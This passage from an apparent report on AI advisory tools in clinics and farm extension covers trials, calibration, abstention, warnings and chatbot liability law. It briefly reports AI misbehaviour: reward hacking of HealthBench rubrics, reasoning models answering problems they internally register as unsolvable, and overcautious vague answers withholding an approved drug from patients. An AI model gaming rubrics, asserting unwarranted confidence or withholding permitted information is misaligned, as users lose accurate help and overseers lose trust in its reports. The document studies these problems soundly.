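PROMPTS seems to work under much more pressure than this example. Hamilton reports 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, with about 30% going to around a dozen nurses. That is 250 to 300 questions per nurse, or less than two minutes per question in an eight-hour shift. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that one helpdesk agent answered up to 100 questions a day before Jacaranda automated the work. The helpdesk would need 30 to 36 people at that rate, or 50 to 60 if each person answered 60 a day. The real workload could be lighter, because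 several messages may belong to one conversation and nurses may use prepared replies, but it still leaves little time to ask a follow-up question.

### AI that checks the clinician

Penda's main constraint is its clinicians' attention. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which replies in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can choose to open. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can ignore its advice.

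Penda also had to decide how often the tool should interrupt clinicians. In early tests, the tool produced red alerts for many gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda made the tool more lenient.

The tool can prompt a clinician to look again. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her find an infant's heart defect she would have missed "on any other day".

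*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose half of its clinicians to get the tool. Outside physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table gives results from the period after a one-month introduction.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
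|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Together, the two columns imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the physicians still found a significant fault in the treatment at about half the visits. They may have been strict, or the notes may have left out things the clinician did.

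Much of the benefit depended on getting clinicians to act on the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then fixed delays in the software, had colleagues coach the users and showed each user how they compared with the others. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it. But their visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the rest.

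It is less clear whether patients got better. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drugs they expected, like the people in Bangalore who preferred antibiotics for a cold.

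Two patients died in cases where the alerts might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The AI recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw one.

OpenAI funded this study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the notes. A later randomised trial had more independent funding, from the Gates Foundation, although OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It included 9,691 patients who saw 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days,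 which included coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

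An expert panel again rated the AI group's notes more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. However, clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may come from the AI's own writing. Patient outcomes are better evidence than the notes of whether the AI helps patients, and they do not yet show a benefit.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

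A human check adds little if the human agrees with everything. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts for this problem and mostly found that clinicians followed the AI's advice too little. It rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 72% of cases.

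This is only modest reassurance about over-reliance. Penda's clinicians had already made their own plan when the AI criticised it, so following the advice meant extra work. A nurse who approves AI-drafted replies can accept a draft with one click but has to write a new answer if she disagrees. If 4% of the drafts were bad, she would read 24 good ones for every bad one and would find it hard to keep reading carefully. The farmer Wu came to trust his app in much the same way after a year of good answers, as did the ASHAs, who at first tested the chatbot with questions they could answer themselves and then checked it less and less.

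A service can test whether its staff catch the chatbot's mistakes by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many they approve. If they approve most of them, the service is paying for a review that does not work as a check.

Careless approval could also expose a health service to damages, because employers in common-law countries usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. A nurse who approved a dangerous answer to a particular patient has a much more direct relationship with that patient than the model's developer does. Penda's system records each red alert and whether the clinician resolved it, so a patient harmed after a clinician ignored a correct alert would have strong written evidence. Cautious clinicians who know this might start to follow every alert, including the 4% that are wrong.

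### Experts who disagree

Escalation also works only if the human knows the answer. Korom and colleagues had two physicians rate the same notes for 1,387 visits. The pairs' agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These physicians had detailed instructions and examples, but a helpdesk nurse with a two-line text message has much less to work from, so the answer a patient gets may depend on who is on duty.

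ASHABot's majority vote is one response to this. If three nurse-midwives each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they answer independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right just 35% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when each nurse-midwife is more likely to be right than wrong. Their answers may also not be independent, because people who took the same course are likely to share mistakes.

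One ASHA thought iron tablets should be taken at night after food, but the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, and she ignored the chatbot. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the chatbot was right. Other ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse-midwife, which would have led them to the right answer here but would be dangerous when the chatbot is wrong.

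### Clinics that patients cannot reach

Even a prompt and correct referral helps only if the patient can follow it. Women in the PROMPTS trial lived 24 minutes from their health facility on average, but the researchers recruited them at those facilities, so the trial left out women who could not get to one. Even in this group, 31% had no access to a motor vehicle for a trip to hospital, and only 27% could easily find 2,000 shillings (a little under $20) if someone in the household needed treatment.

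Jacaranda has tried to help women get to hospital as well as advise them. After Faith Asayo reported bleeding early in pregnancy, an emergency transport service took her from her home to hospital. Hamilton describes another woman with a headache, fever and bleeding who lived two hours from the nearest hospital by public transport. PROMPTS advised her to go, and a nurse phoned afterwards to check that she had been treated.

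*Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI*, from AI4D, a programme that supports PROMPTS, reports that 90% of the high-risk cases the service flags receive timely hospital care. Many of those women might have gone to hospital anyway, since someone worried enough to text about bleeding is already thinking about getting help. The trial is better evidence of what the service adds, and it found little change in care for danger signs.

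One ASHA had met parents who could not afford hospital treatment for their underweight babies. She had not known what to tell them, so she asked the chatbot how to care for such babies at home. Referring every underweight baby to hospital would look safe in a triage test, but it would leave these parents with no advice they could use. A helpdesk nurse who has more than two minutes for the conversation can ask whether the family has transport and money, and explain what to do in the meantime.

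## When an advisory system should answer, ask, warn or refuse

Before a nurse or an extension officer sees a question, an advisory system has to decide whether to answer it, ask for a missing fact, add a warning, pass it on or decline. Most chatbots leave that choice to the language model. KrishokTech, a Bengali farm advice system built at North South University in Dhaka, uses fixed rules for most of these decisions (Reza, Maria and colleagues, *KrishokTech*, 2026). Some of the same researchers also made the KrishokChat dataset, on which models mostly failed to ask or refuse when they should have.

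### KrishokTech's checks

A question goes through five steps.

1. Software converts regional and Latin-letter spellings to standard terms and looks for dangerous requests, such as how to apply the highly toxic weedkiller paraquat. A match ends the exchange with the number of a farm call centre, or of the emergency service if the message suggests poisoning or self-harm.
2. If the farmer wants a treatment but has not named a crop, the system asks which crop it is. Until it knows, it offers only general guidance without chemicals.
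3. It searches for guidance on that crop. If the farmer types "potato" but the photo shows rice, it holds back chemical advice until the farmer chooses one.
4. A language model drafts an answer from the passages found.
5. Software compares each dose in the draft with those passages and with the range that Bangladesh's agricultural research institutes allow. It deletes any sentence with an unsupported dose and sends the rest.

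The second step did well on real questions. Of 200 that Bangladeshi farmers had asked, mostly on Facebook and advice sites, 30 did not name a crop. The system stopped all 30 and let the other 170 through. A language model doing the same job stopped only 10% of the questions instead of 15%. A rule can easily check for a crop name, but this check does not catch questions that name the crop and misidentify the pest.

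The spelling conversion in the first step also matters. The researchers invented 85 dangerous requests in Latin letters or indirect wording. A version of the check that matched only formal spellings caught one of them, and the full version caught all 85. Farmers will probably use spellings that the researchers did not think of.

The third step addresses the kind of mistake that may have destroyed Wu's sesame in Anhui, where the app seems to have used a recipe for soybeans. Without a crop filter, 36.5% of 400 searches returned at least one passage about the wrong crop in the top five results. The filter reduced this to zero, according to its own list of crop names. The researchers then read 30 of the filtered results and found that four still mentioned plants missing from the list, such as carrots and sweet potatoes. KrishokTech also covers only six groups of crops so far, not including sesame.

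To test the dose check, Reza and colleagues put 118 errors into 38 correct answers. The check caught 114 of the errors (97%) and rejected none of the original answers. On a larger set of 350 errors, it caught 296 (85%).

| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 76 of 76 |
| Dose too low | 67 of 67 |
| Wrong chemical | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented waiting time before harvest | 65% |

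The check is very good at catching wrong numbers but misses about one wrong chemical in seven. It also covers only sentences that contain a dose, so it would miss a sentence that recommends fomesafen for sesame without giving an amount.

When the software deletes a bad dose, the farmer is left without one. The website shows what the software removed, but a farmer who still wants to spray may ask the shop instead. The system would be safer if it added the call centre's number whenever the software deletes a dose, as it already does for dangerous requests.

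All of these tests measure whether the software follows its own rules. Nobody has yet measured whether farmers who use KrishokTech make better decisions or lose fewer crops.

### What a text message leaves out

Many farmers have only a basic phone, so the advice may have to fit into a text message. A single message in Bengali script holds 70 characters, and each part of a longer one holds 67, so an answer within KrishokTech's 160-character limit can take three parts. The researchers shortened 100 long answers in four ways and counted how many still contained the dose and the chemical.

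| Method | Dose kept | Chemical kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the text at the limit | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Language model | 89 | 56 | 51 |
| Rules, first version | 92 | 34 | 32 |
| Rules, second version | 94 | 63 | 61 |

The second set of rules did better than it appears, because only 67 of the answers named a chemical that the scoring software recognised. But the rules and the scoring software used overlapping lists of chemicals, which probably raised the rules' score. One answer from the language model contained an invented value, and none from the second set of rules did.

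Shortening can make advice dangerous. The first set of rules usually kept the dose but dropped the name of the chemical, so a farmer could have received "2 g per litre" without knowing which chemical to use. A message without room for both should omit both and give the call centre's number. The comparison did not score anything else a farmer might need, such as an instruction to wear gloves.

### Officers who review the draft

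Pezego-HITL, a service in Ghana, also has automatic checks, but an extension officer then approves or edits the advice. Software looks up a pest report in a pesticide database, and a language model drafts the advice. A second check compares the draft with the registered products, the crop's growth stage and the dose limits before it goes to the officer.

The service also stores approved advice and reuses it for a new report if the crop, pest and growth stage match exactly and a similarity score is at least 0.83. The farmer then gets an answer without a new review. This saves the officers a lot of work, but an officer's mistake could reach every farmer with a matching report.

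*Pezego-HITL* reports a test with 1,240 simulated pest reports, 60% of which got a stored answer. Another language model rated 94% of all the answers as compliant with the pesticide rules, compared with 62% when the underlying model was used alone. But the rating model had missed 3 of 19 drafts that officers thought needed changing, and the reports did not come from real farmers, so the 94% is a rough estimate of how the service would do with them.

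Those 19 drafts are more informative. They came from 135 reports that officers produced and reviewed at training workshops, and the officers accepted the other 116, or 86%. In 16 of the 19, they changed the choice of pesticide or the dose. Some of these edits only added a local brand name, but the drafts seem to have been weakest on the details where a mistake can do the most damage.

### A rule for answering or waiting

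If 86% of drafts are good enough, should the farmer get the draft at once or wait for an officer? It depends on what a mistake costs and what waiting costs. Let

- c be the chance that the advice is right,
- B the farmer's gain if it is right,
- L the farmer's loss if it is wrong, and
- k the cost of waiting for a human who is reliably right.

The expected value of answering at once is

cB − (1 − c)L.

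Silence is worth 0, if the farmer then does nothing. Answering is better than silence when cB > (1 − c)L, which rearranges to

c > L ÷ (B + L).

Waiting for the human is worth B − k. Answering at once is better than waiting when cB − (1 − c)L > B − k, or

c > 1 − k ÷ (B + L).

Suppose that good advice gains the farmer 20, bad advice loses 100 and waiting costs 6. The two bars are then 100 ÷ 120 = 0.83 and 1 − 6 ÷ 120 = 0.95. The system should answer if it is at least 95% likely to be right and otherwise pass the question to a human. If no human is available, it should answer above 83% and stay silent below that. (The similarity score of 0.83 in Ghana is unrelated. It measures how alike two reports are, which is different from the chance that the advice is right.)

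With these values, an immediate answer with an 86% chance of being right is worth about 3, and an officer's answer is worth 14. The review is worth waiting for unless the delay reduces the answer's value by more than about 17. It might do so if caterpillars are stripping the maize and the officer, who supports about 1,500 farmers on average, needs three days to reply.

The bars depend on the question. If a mistake could poison someone and L is 1,000, they rise to 0.98 and 0.994, so a service should not use the same bars for planting dates and pesticide doses. They fall if the alternatives are worse than the formulas assume. If the human is right 97% of the time, the second bar drops from 0.95 to 0.92. Silence is worth less than 0 if the farmer then follows a dealer who is right 60% of the time. In that case, a system that is right 70% of the time is better than silence, though both lose the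 farmer money on average.

Asking a question can be better than any of these. Suppose the farmer has not named the crop, so c is 0.70. If asking costs 1 and the reply raises c to 0.97, the answer is worth about 15, slightly more than waiting for a human. This works only if the farmer knows the missing fact. *ClinAlign* (2026), which sets out principles for medical chatbots, separates doubts that a conversation can clear up from doubts that need an examination or a test. A patient can tell a chatbot when a headache began, but a doubt that only a blood test can settle calls for a referral.

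### Confidence that does not match results

The rule requires the true value of c, but a system has only its own estimate. Suppose it estimates c at 95% but is right 80% of the time. By its estimate, answering is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, the same as waiting for a human. Answering is actually worth 0.80 × 20 − 0.20 × 100 = −4, so the farmer loses 4 on average with each answer, even though the system has followed the rule correctly.

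Calibration error measures this gap. To calculate it, researchers sort a system's answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups. If 60 answers claim 95% and are right 80% of the time, and 40 claim 70% and are right 70% of the time, it is

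0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

To be useful, a system's confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to send to a human.

If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, the service can set a confidence threshold and answer only the questions above it. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but also fewer answers. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* that this trade-off can be worse outside English. They tested 25 models on matching questions in 14 languages. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of its accepted English answers were right, which let through 85% of the questions. With the same threshold, the accuracy of accepted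 answers fell to 91.3% in Hindi, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. The models were less accurate in these languages, but their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

The service could raise the threshold for Tamil until 95% of its answers are right again, but it would then answer only 60% of questions. The study's percentages give the following results for 1,000 questions.

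| | English threshold | Higher threshold for Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 570 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 30 |
| Questions not answered | 200 | 400 |

With B = 20 and L = 100, the English threshold is worth 6,400 and the higher one 8,400, even if people who get no answer get no other help. The higher threshold is better for Tamil speakers as a group, but twice as many of them need help from a human or go without an answer.

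The exact figures from this study may not apply to farm advice in Bengali. Its models choose among fixed options, such as whether a request is harmful, instead of writing advice, and it did not test Bengali. Research on other kinds of model has found similar problems, though. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found larger calibration errors in languages with little training text, in one comparison 37% against 17%. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

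One cause may be the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that doing this training in widely used languages can make a model much more confident in smaller languages too, with little or no gain in accuracy.

A service can fix part of the problem by resetting the thresholds. When Du and colleagues did this using 200 questions with known answers in each language, accuracy on new questions rose to 94.7%. A charity could prepare that many questions in a few weeks. It should use questions that local people wrote, because the models scored higher on AI translations of English test questions than on human translations of the same questions. Accuracy also depends on the underlying model. Eight of the 25 models, all built on Qwen3.8, lost 14 to 18 percentage points in Tamil,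 and none of the others lost more than 6.

### Models that seldom ask or abstain

KrishokTech has a fixed rule for when to ask. General models have to detect missing information without such a rule, and they often fail. *CARE-Bench* tests this by revealing a patient's story in stages. At some stages the right response is to ask a question, because the patient has not yet said enough for anyone to recommend care.

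In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 135 of these stages, 37 of which called for a question. The best model recognised 10 of the 37 and the worst recognised none. Two of the models that almost never saw the need for a question still recognised 22 of the 26 cases that needed urgent care, so a good score on emergencies is little evidence that a model will ask when it should. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the models might do better with it.

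When asked separately whether there was enough information to recommend care, one model, Jev, caught 36 of the 37 cases where there was not, up from 3. But it also called for a needless question at 54 of the 98 stages where the patient had said enough. With a stricter threshold, it caught 26 of the 37 cases and called for 15 needless questions.

The stricter threshold avoids 39 needless questions but misses ten more cases, so it is not necessarily better. If a needless question takes half a minute of the patient's time and a premature answer could keep someone at home with a serious illness, it is worth asking 39 extra questions to catch those ten. The extra questions do more harm if people give up when a chatbot asks too much, and most consultations in the Sichuan and Chongqing pilot never reached the end.

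When no clarifying question would help, the system should abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for *AbstentionBench* on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training a model to reason step by step made it 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. Current models are much stronger, but we can't safely assume they abstain better, because training that made earlier models more capable also made them worse at abstaining.

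*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that most models became less certain of their answers to medical questions when "abstain" was one of the options. A farm service could similarly give its model a list of permitted actions that includes asking, referring and declining, instead of just telling it to answer.

### Disclaimers and hedges

Chatbots used to warn people more often that they were not doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97%. The 26.3% figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5, but the share fell every year. Answers about the safety of medicines had the lowest share, at 2.5% across all years.

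The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and that advice is still very common. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% recommended seeing a professional, though human readers, who were stricter, put the figure at 74% in a sample. Only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. Twenty-one of the models included one in under 2% of their answers, and one model did so in about nine out of ten.

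Disclaimers may do little to help the user, whatever they do for the provider in court. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

More detailed warnings lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 American adults. Some saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes, while the others also read cards about particular risks, with examples of bad health answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.13 in the first group and 2.73 in the second. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general.

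But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Lower trust is an improvement if people were trusting too much, but someone who trusts every answer a little less still doesn't know which answers to check. The study also measured only what people said, and a frightened parent at night may act differently.

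Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured behaviour in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answers, while the others also saw how unsure the AI was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word.

None of these displays made people more accurate, and two had worrying effects. People who saw doubt marked word by word agreed with the AI more often (73%, against 67% without marking). People who saw it marked step by step opened the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web less. Perhaps the detail made the answer look already checked. The doubt scores came from the model itself, and such scores often understate the chance of error, so the displays may have drawn attention to the wrong places.

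The wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a smaller effect. This favours plain, first-person wording, but it does not mean that a chatbot should hedge every answer.

### A warning the user can act on

A warning on every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. If 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong and all 1,000 carry the same warning, the reader learns only that each answer has a 3% risk of being wrong. If the system instead warns about 100 answers, including 20 of the 30 wrong ones, one in five answers with a warning is wrong, compared with one in 90 of the rest. That higher risk makes it worth looking up the product or making a phone call when an answer has a warning.

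A useful warning should also name the doubtful fact and a check the user can make. Instead of a general line, Wu's app could have displayed a warning that it could not confirm fomesafen is safe on sesame, and that Wu should check that the label listed sesame or call Anhui's farm advice line before buying the herbicide.

The check has to be one the user can carry out. A farmer in Uganda who bought a repackaged product without a label cannot read the instructions, but spraying a single row first might help. Advice to "consult a professional" is of little use to a patient with no clinic nearby, so the chatbot could instead name the signs that make the journey urgent, such as a headache that reached full strength within seconds.

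The experiments on warnings support this idea only indirectly. The cards in the study by Zhou and colleagues described general risks, and the coloured words in the other experiment came with no suggested check. Researchers could easily test specific warnings by giving farmers answers with known errors and counting how many errors they catch with each kind of warning.

Specific warnings also depend on identifying where the system is likely to be wrong. The model's confidence is a poor guide to this, so checks against outside records look more promising. For example, if the software cannot find sesame among the crops approved for the herbicide fomesafen, there is a clear reason to warn the user, even when the model's confidence is high.

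### What HealthBench rewards

Developers work towards the tests they use, so it matters whether those tests reward the right kind of caution. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote separate criteria for each. An answer gains points for meeting some criteria and loses points for specific faults. Its score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

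*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example about neck pain from leaning over a phone. Direct instructions for relieving the pain earn 9 points, and advice to text less and call more earns 6. An answer loses 5 points if it does not tell the user to get help should numbness develop or headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. If these were the only criteria, an answer with both kinds of advice but no mention of the danger signs would score

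(9 + 6 − 5) ÷ 15 = 67%.

An answer that only told the user to see a doctor about those signs would score 0, so HealthBench heavily penalises empty, cautious replies. It also takes off a third of the points for leaving out when to get help.

Other criteria reward asking for more information. In a nausea and vomiting case from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), an answer earns 7 points for suggesting that it needs more context, such as whether the person has a fever or is pregnant. It loses 6 for recommending an ambulance without first asking about or looking for danger signs. The test also has a group of conversations about hedging. In one, reproduced in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the user demands a final answer about the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information.

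HealthBench gives much better incentives than a test that awards one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 76.1% of its criteria depend on what an answer includes and only 22.5% on what it leaves out, so a developer can raise the score by training a model to mention more. In a third of 718 comparisons in that study, the criteria favoured the trained model while judges without the criteria preferred the original. A longer answer can be worse for a farmer reading a 160-character text message.

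Recent models still miss many of the points. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored eight models on the test's 610 mental health conversations, and their average scores were between 57% and 63%.

### The cost of too much caution

Using the earlier values, an answer that is 97% likely to be right is worth about 16 to the farmer, who loses that value if the system refuses. Refusing still looks safe because nobody can point to a harmful sentence. Sending the question to a human loses only about 2 compared with answering at once, but it also lengthens the queue and may delay someone else's urgent question.

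Some systems avoid needless referrals fairly well. KrishokTech's first check referred 9 of the 200 farmers' questions to the call centre. Eight were outside its subject, such as questions about livestock or training, and one was a false alarm about safety. In the HealthBench conversations that You and colleagues used, each of the five models recommended immediate emergency care for at most 6 of 134 people who did not need it.

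A system can also be cautious by giving a vaguer answer, which is harder to spot than a refusal. Flathers and colleagues wrote the same cases in the words of a clinician, a relative and the patient. One case was binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. The models suggested the drug in 92% of answers when a clinician asked what to recommend, but in only 18% when the patient asked.

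There are good reasons to treat the two differently. Lisdexamfetamine is a prescription stimulant that people can misuse, and the models almost never gave patients a dose, which seems right. But hearing that an approved drug exists does a patient little harm, and it gives them something definite to ask about in a ten-minute appointment. When patients asked specifically about medication, the models named the drug in 79% of answers, so the vague answers mostly affected people who did not already know to ask about a drug.

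## Moffatt v. Air Canada and negligent advice in English law

A provider deciding how cautious its chatbot should be also needs to know when a wrong answer will cost it money. The best-known common-law ruling on this concerns a Canadian airline's website, and it draws on much older English law on careless advice. English decisions do not bind courts in Kenya, Nigeria or India, but lawyers there often cite them.

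### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not give the discount for trips already taken. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for a partial refund and did not get it.

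The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ruled on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

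Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which English lawyers usually call negligent misstatement. Under this rule, a speaker who carelessly makes a false statement must compensate a person who reasonably relied on it. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved every element of the claim.

- Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was misleading. The airline's own bereavement page contradicted it, and an employee had admitted as much by email.
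- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
- Moffatt relied on the answer, and reasonably, having no way of knowing which part of the website was right.
- Moffatt lost money, because they would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His sums seem to contain two slips of C$10, both in the airline's favour.)

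The ruling decided less than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list on private law, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Rivers decided the case on written submissions from Moffatt, who had no lawyer, and an Air Canada employee. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been AI, as National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* points out. Rivers also cited no evidence about what the airline had done to keep the chatbot accurate. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them. A company that submitted its terms and records of testing its chatbot might do better.

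The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the correct rule. Rivers did not think that a customer had to follow the link. Another court might disagree, or it might reduce the award for the customer's carelessness, a possibility Rivers did not discuss.

Air Canada had also written the rule that its chatbot got wrong. A charity whose chatbot gives the wrong dose of a weedkiller has made a mistake about something other than its own rules, which is much easier to do despite reasonable care. That difference may partly explain why the Hangzhou court was more lenient, since its case concerned a college that the defendant did not run.

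A German court has since rejected a similar argument. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against two doctors whose company's chatbot had falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court held that they could not blame the chatbot as a third party. A consumer organisation brought the case to stop the false claims, not to compensate a patient, and the court allowed a further appeal. In California, AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

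DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on the companies' own websites. Two cases are weak evidence for that, especially as each chatbot misdescribed the business that ran it.

### Responsibility for careless words

Until 1963, someone in England who lost money through a careless statement could usually sue only if they had a contract with the speaker. Hedley Byrne v Heller changed that. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank, Heller, supplied a favourable reference for free and "without responsibility". The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

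The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a bank could owe a duty of care in such a case. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes Lord Morris's reasoning that a person who undertakes to use a special skill for someone who relies on it owes that person a duty of care, even if there is no contract and the service consists of words. A charity therefore cannot escape liability just because its advice is free. But the agency recovered nothing because, according to *Hedley Byrne Heller*, the bank's disclaimer was enough to discharge any duty.

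The provider of a general chatbot might argue that it never claimed any skill in farming or medicine. The Privy Council's decision in *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, an Australian appeal, gives this argument some support. An insurance company had answered a question about an investment, and the majority held that it owed only an honest answer because it was not in the business of giving such advice and did not claim to be competent at it. Lord Reid and Lord Morris dissented, and English judges have since tended to prefer their view. Even under the majority's view, the argument would not help a service that advertises farm advice.

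These rules matter most when the loss is purely financial. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that liability for economic harm generally depends on a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. A grower whose maize dies from the wrong weedkiller has suffered property damage, but one who plants on the wrong date and harvests less has probably suffered only economic loss and would have to show that the service had assumed responsibility for its advice.

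### The hospital receptionist in Darnley

In May 2010 somebody hit Michael Darnley, aged 26, on the head in south London. A friend drove him to a hospital in Croydon, where the receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours to be seen, but a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at his mother's house within an hour and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have stayed if he had known about the nurse, and that earlier surgery would have given him a near full recovery.

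Darnley nevertheless lost at trial and in the Court of Appeal. Judges thought that receptionists gave waiting times as a courtesy and that leaving was his own decision. The UK Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018).

The Supreme Court held that the hospital owed the patient a duty of care once the receptionist had booked him in. The duty included taking care not to give him misleading information that could foreseeably cause injury. The hospital trust owed this duty whether a doctor or a receptionist gave the information. The speaker's job affected only the standard of care, which was that of an averagely competent receptionist. The patient's decision to leave did not break the chain of causation, because it was foreseeable and he had made it partly because of the wrong information.

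An AI that only gives advice leaves the user to act on it, so without this ruling its provider could always argue that the user had chosen to act. A hospital that replaced its receptionist with a chatbot would presumably owe the same duty.

The court also drew on an earlier case in which an ambulance service wrongly assured a caller that an ambulance would arrive shortly. With accurate information, the patient could have travelled another way. A text service that promises a nurse's reply within 15 minutes could face the same argument from a woman who waited at home all night for one.

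But Darnley was already in the hospital's care. Someone who types a question into a general chatbot at home has no such relationship with its developer, so a court would have to decide whether to extend the duty.

### Six questions about a stopped medicine

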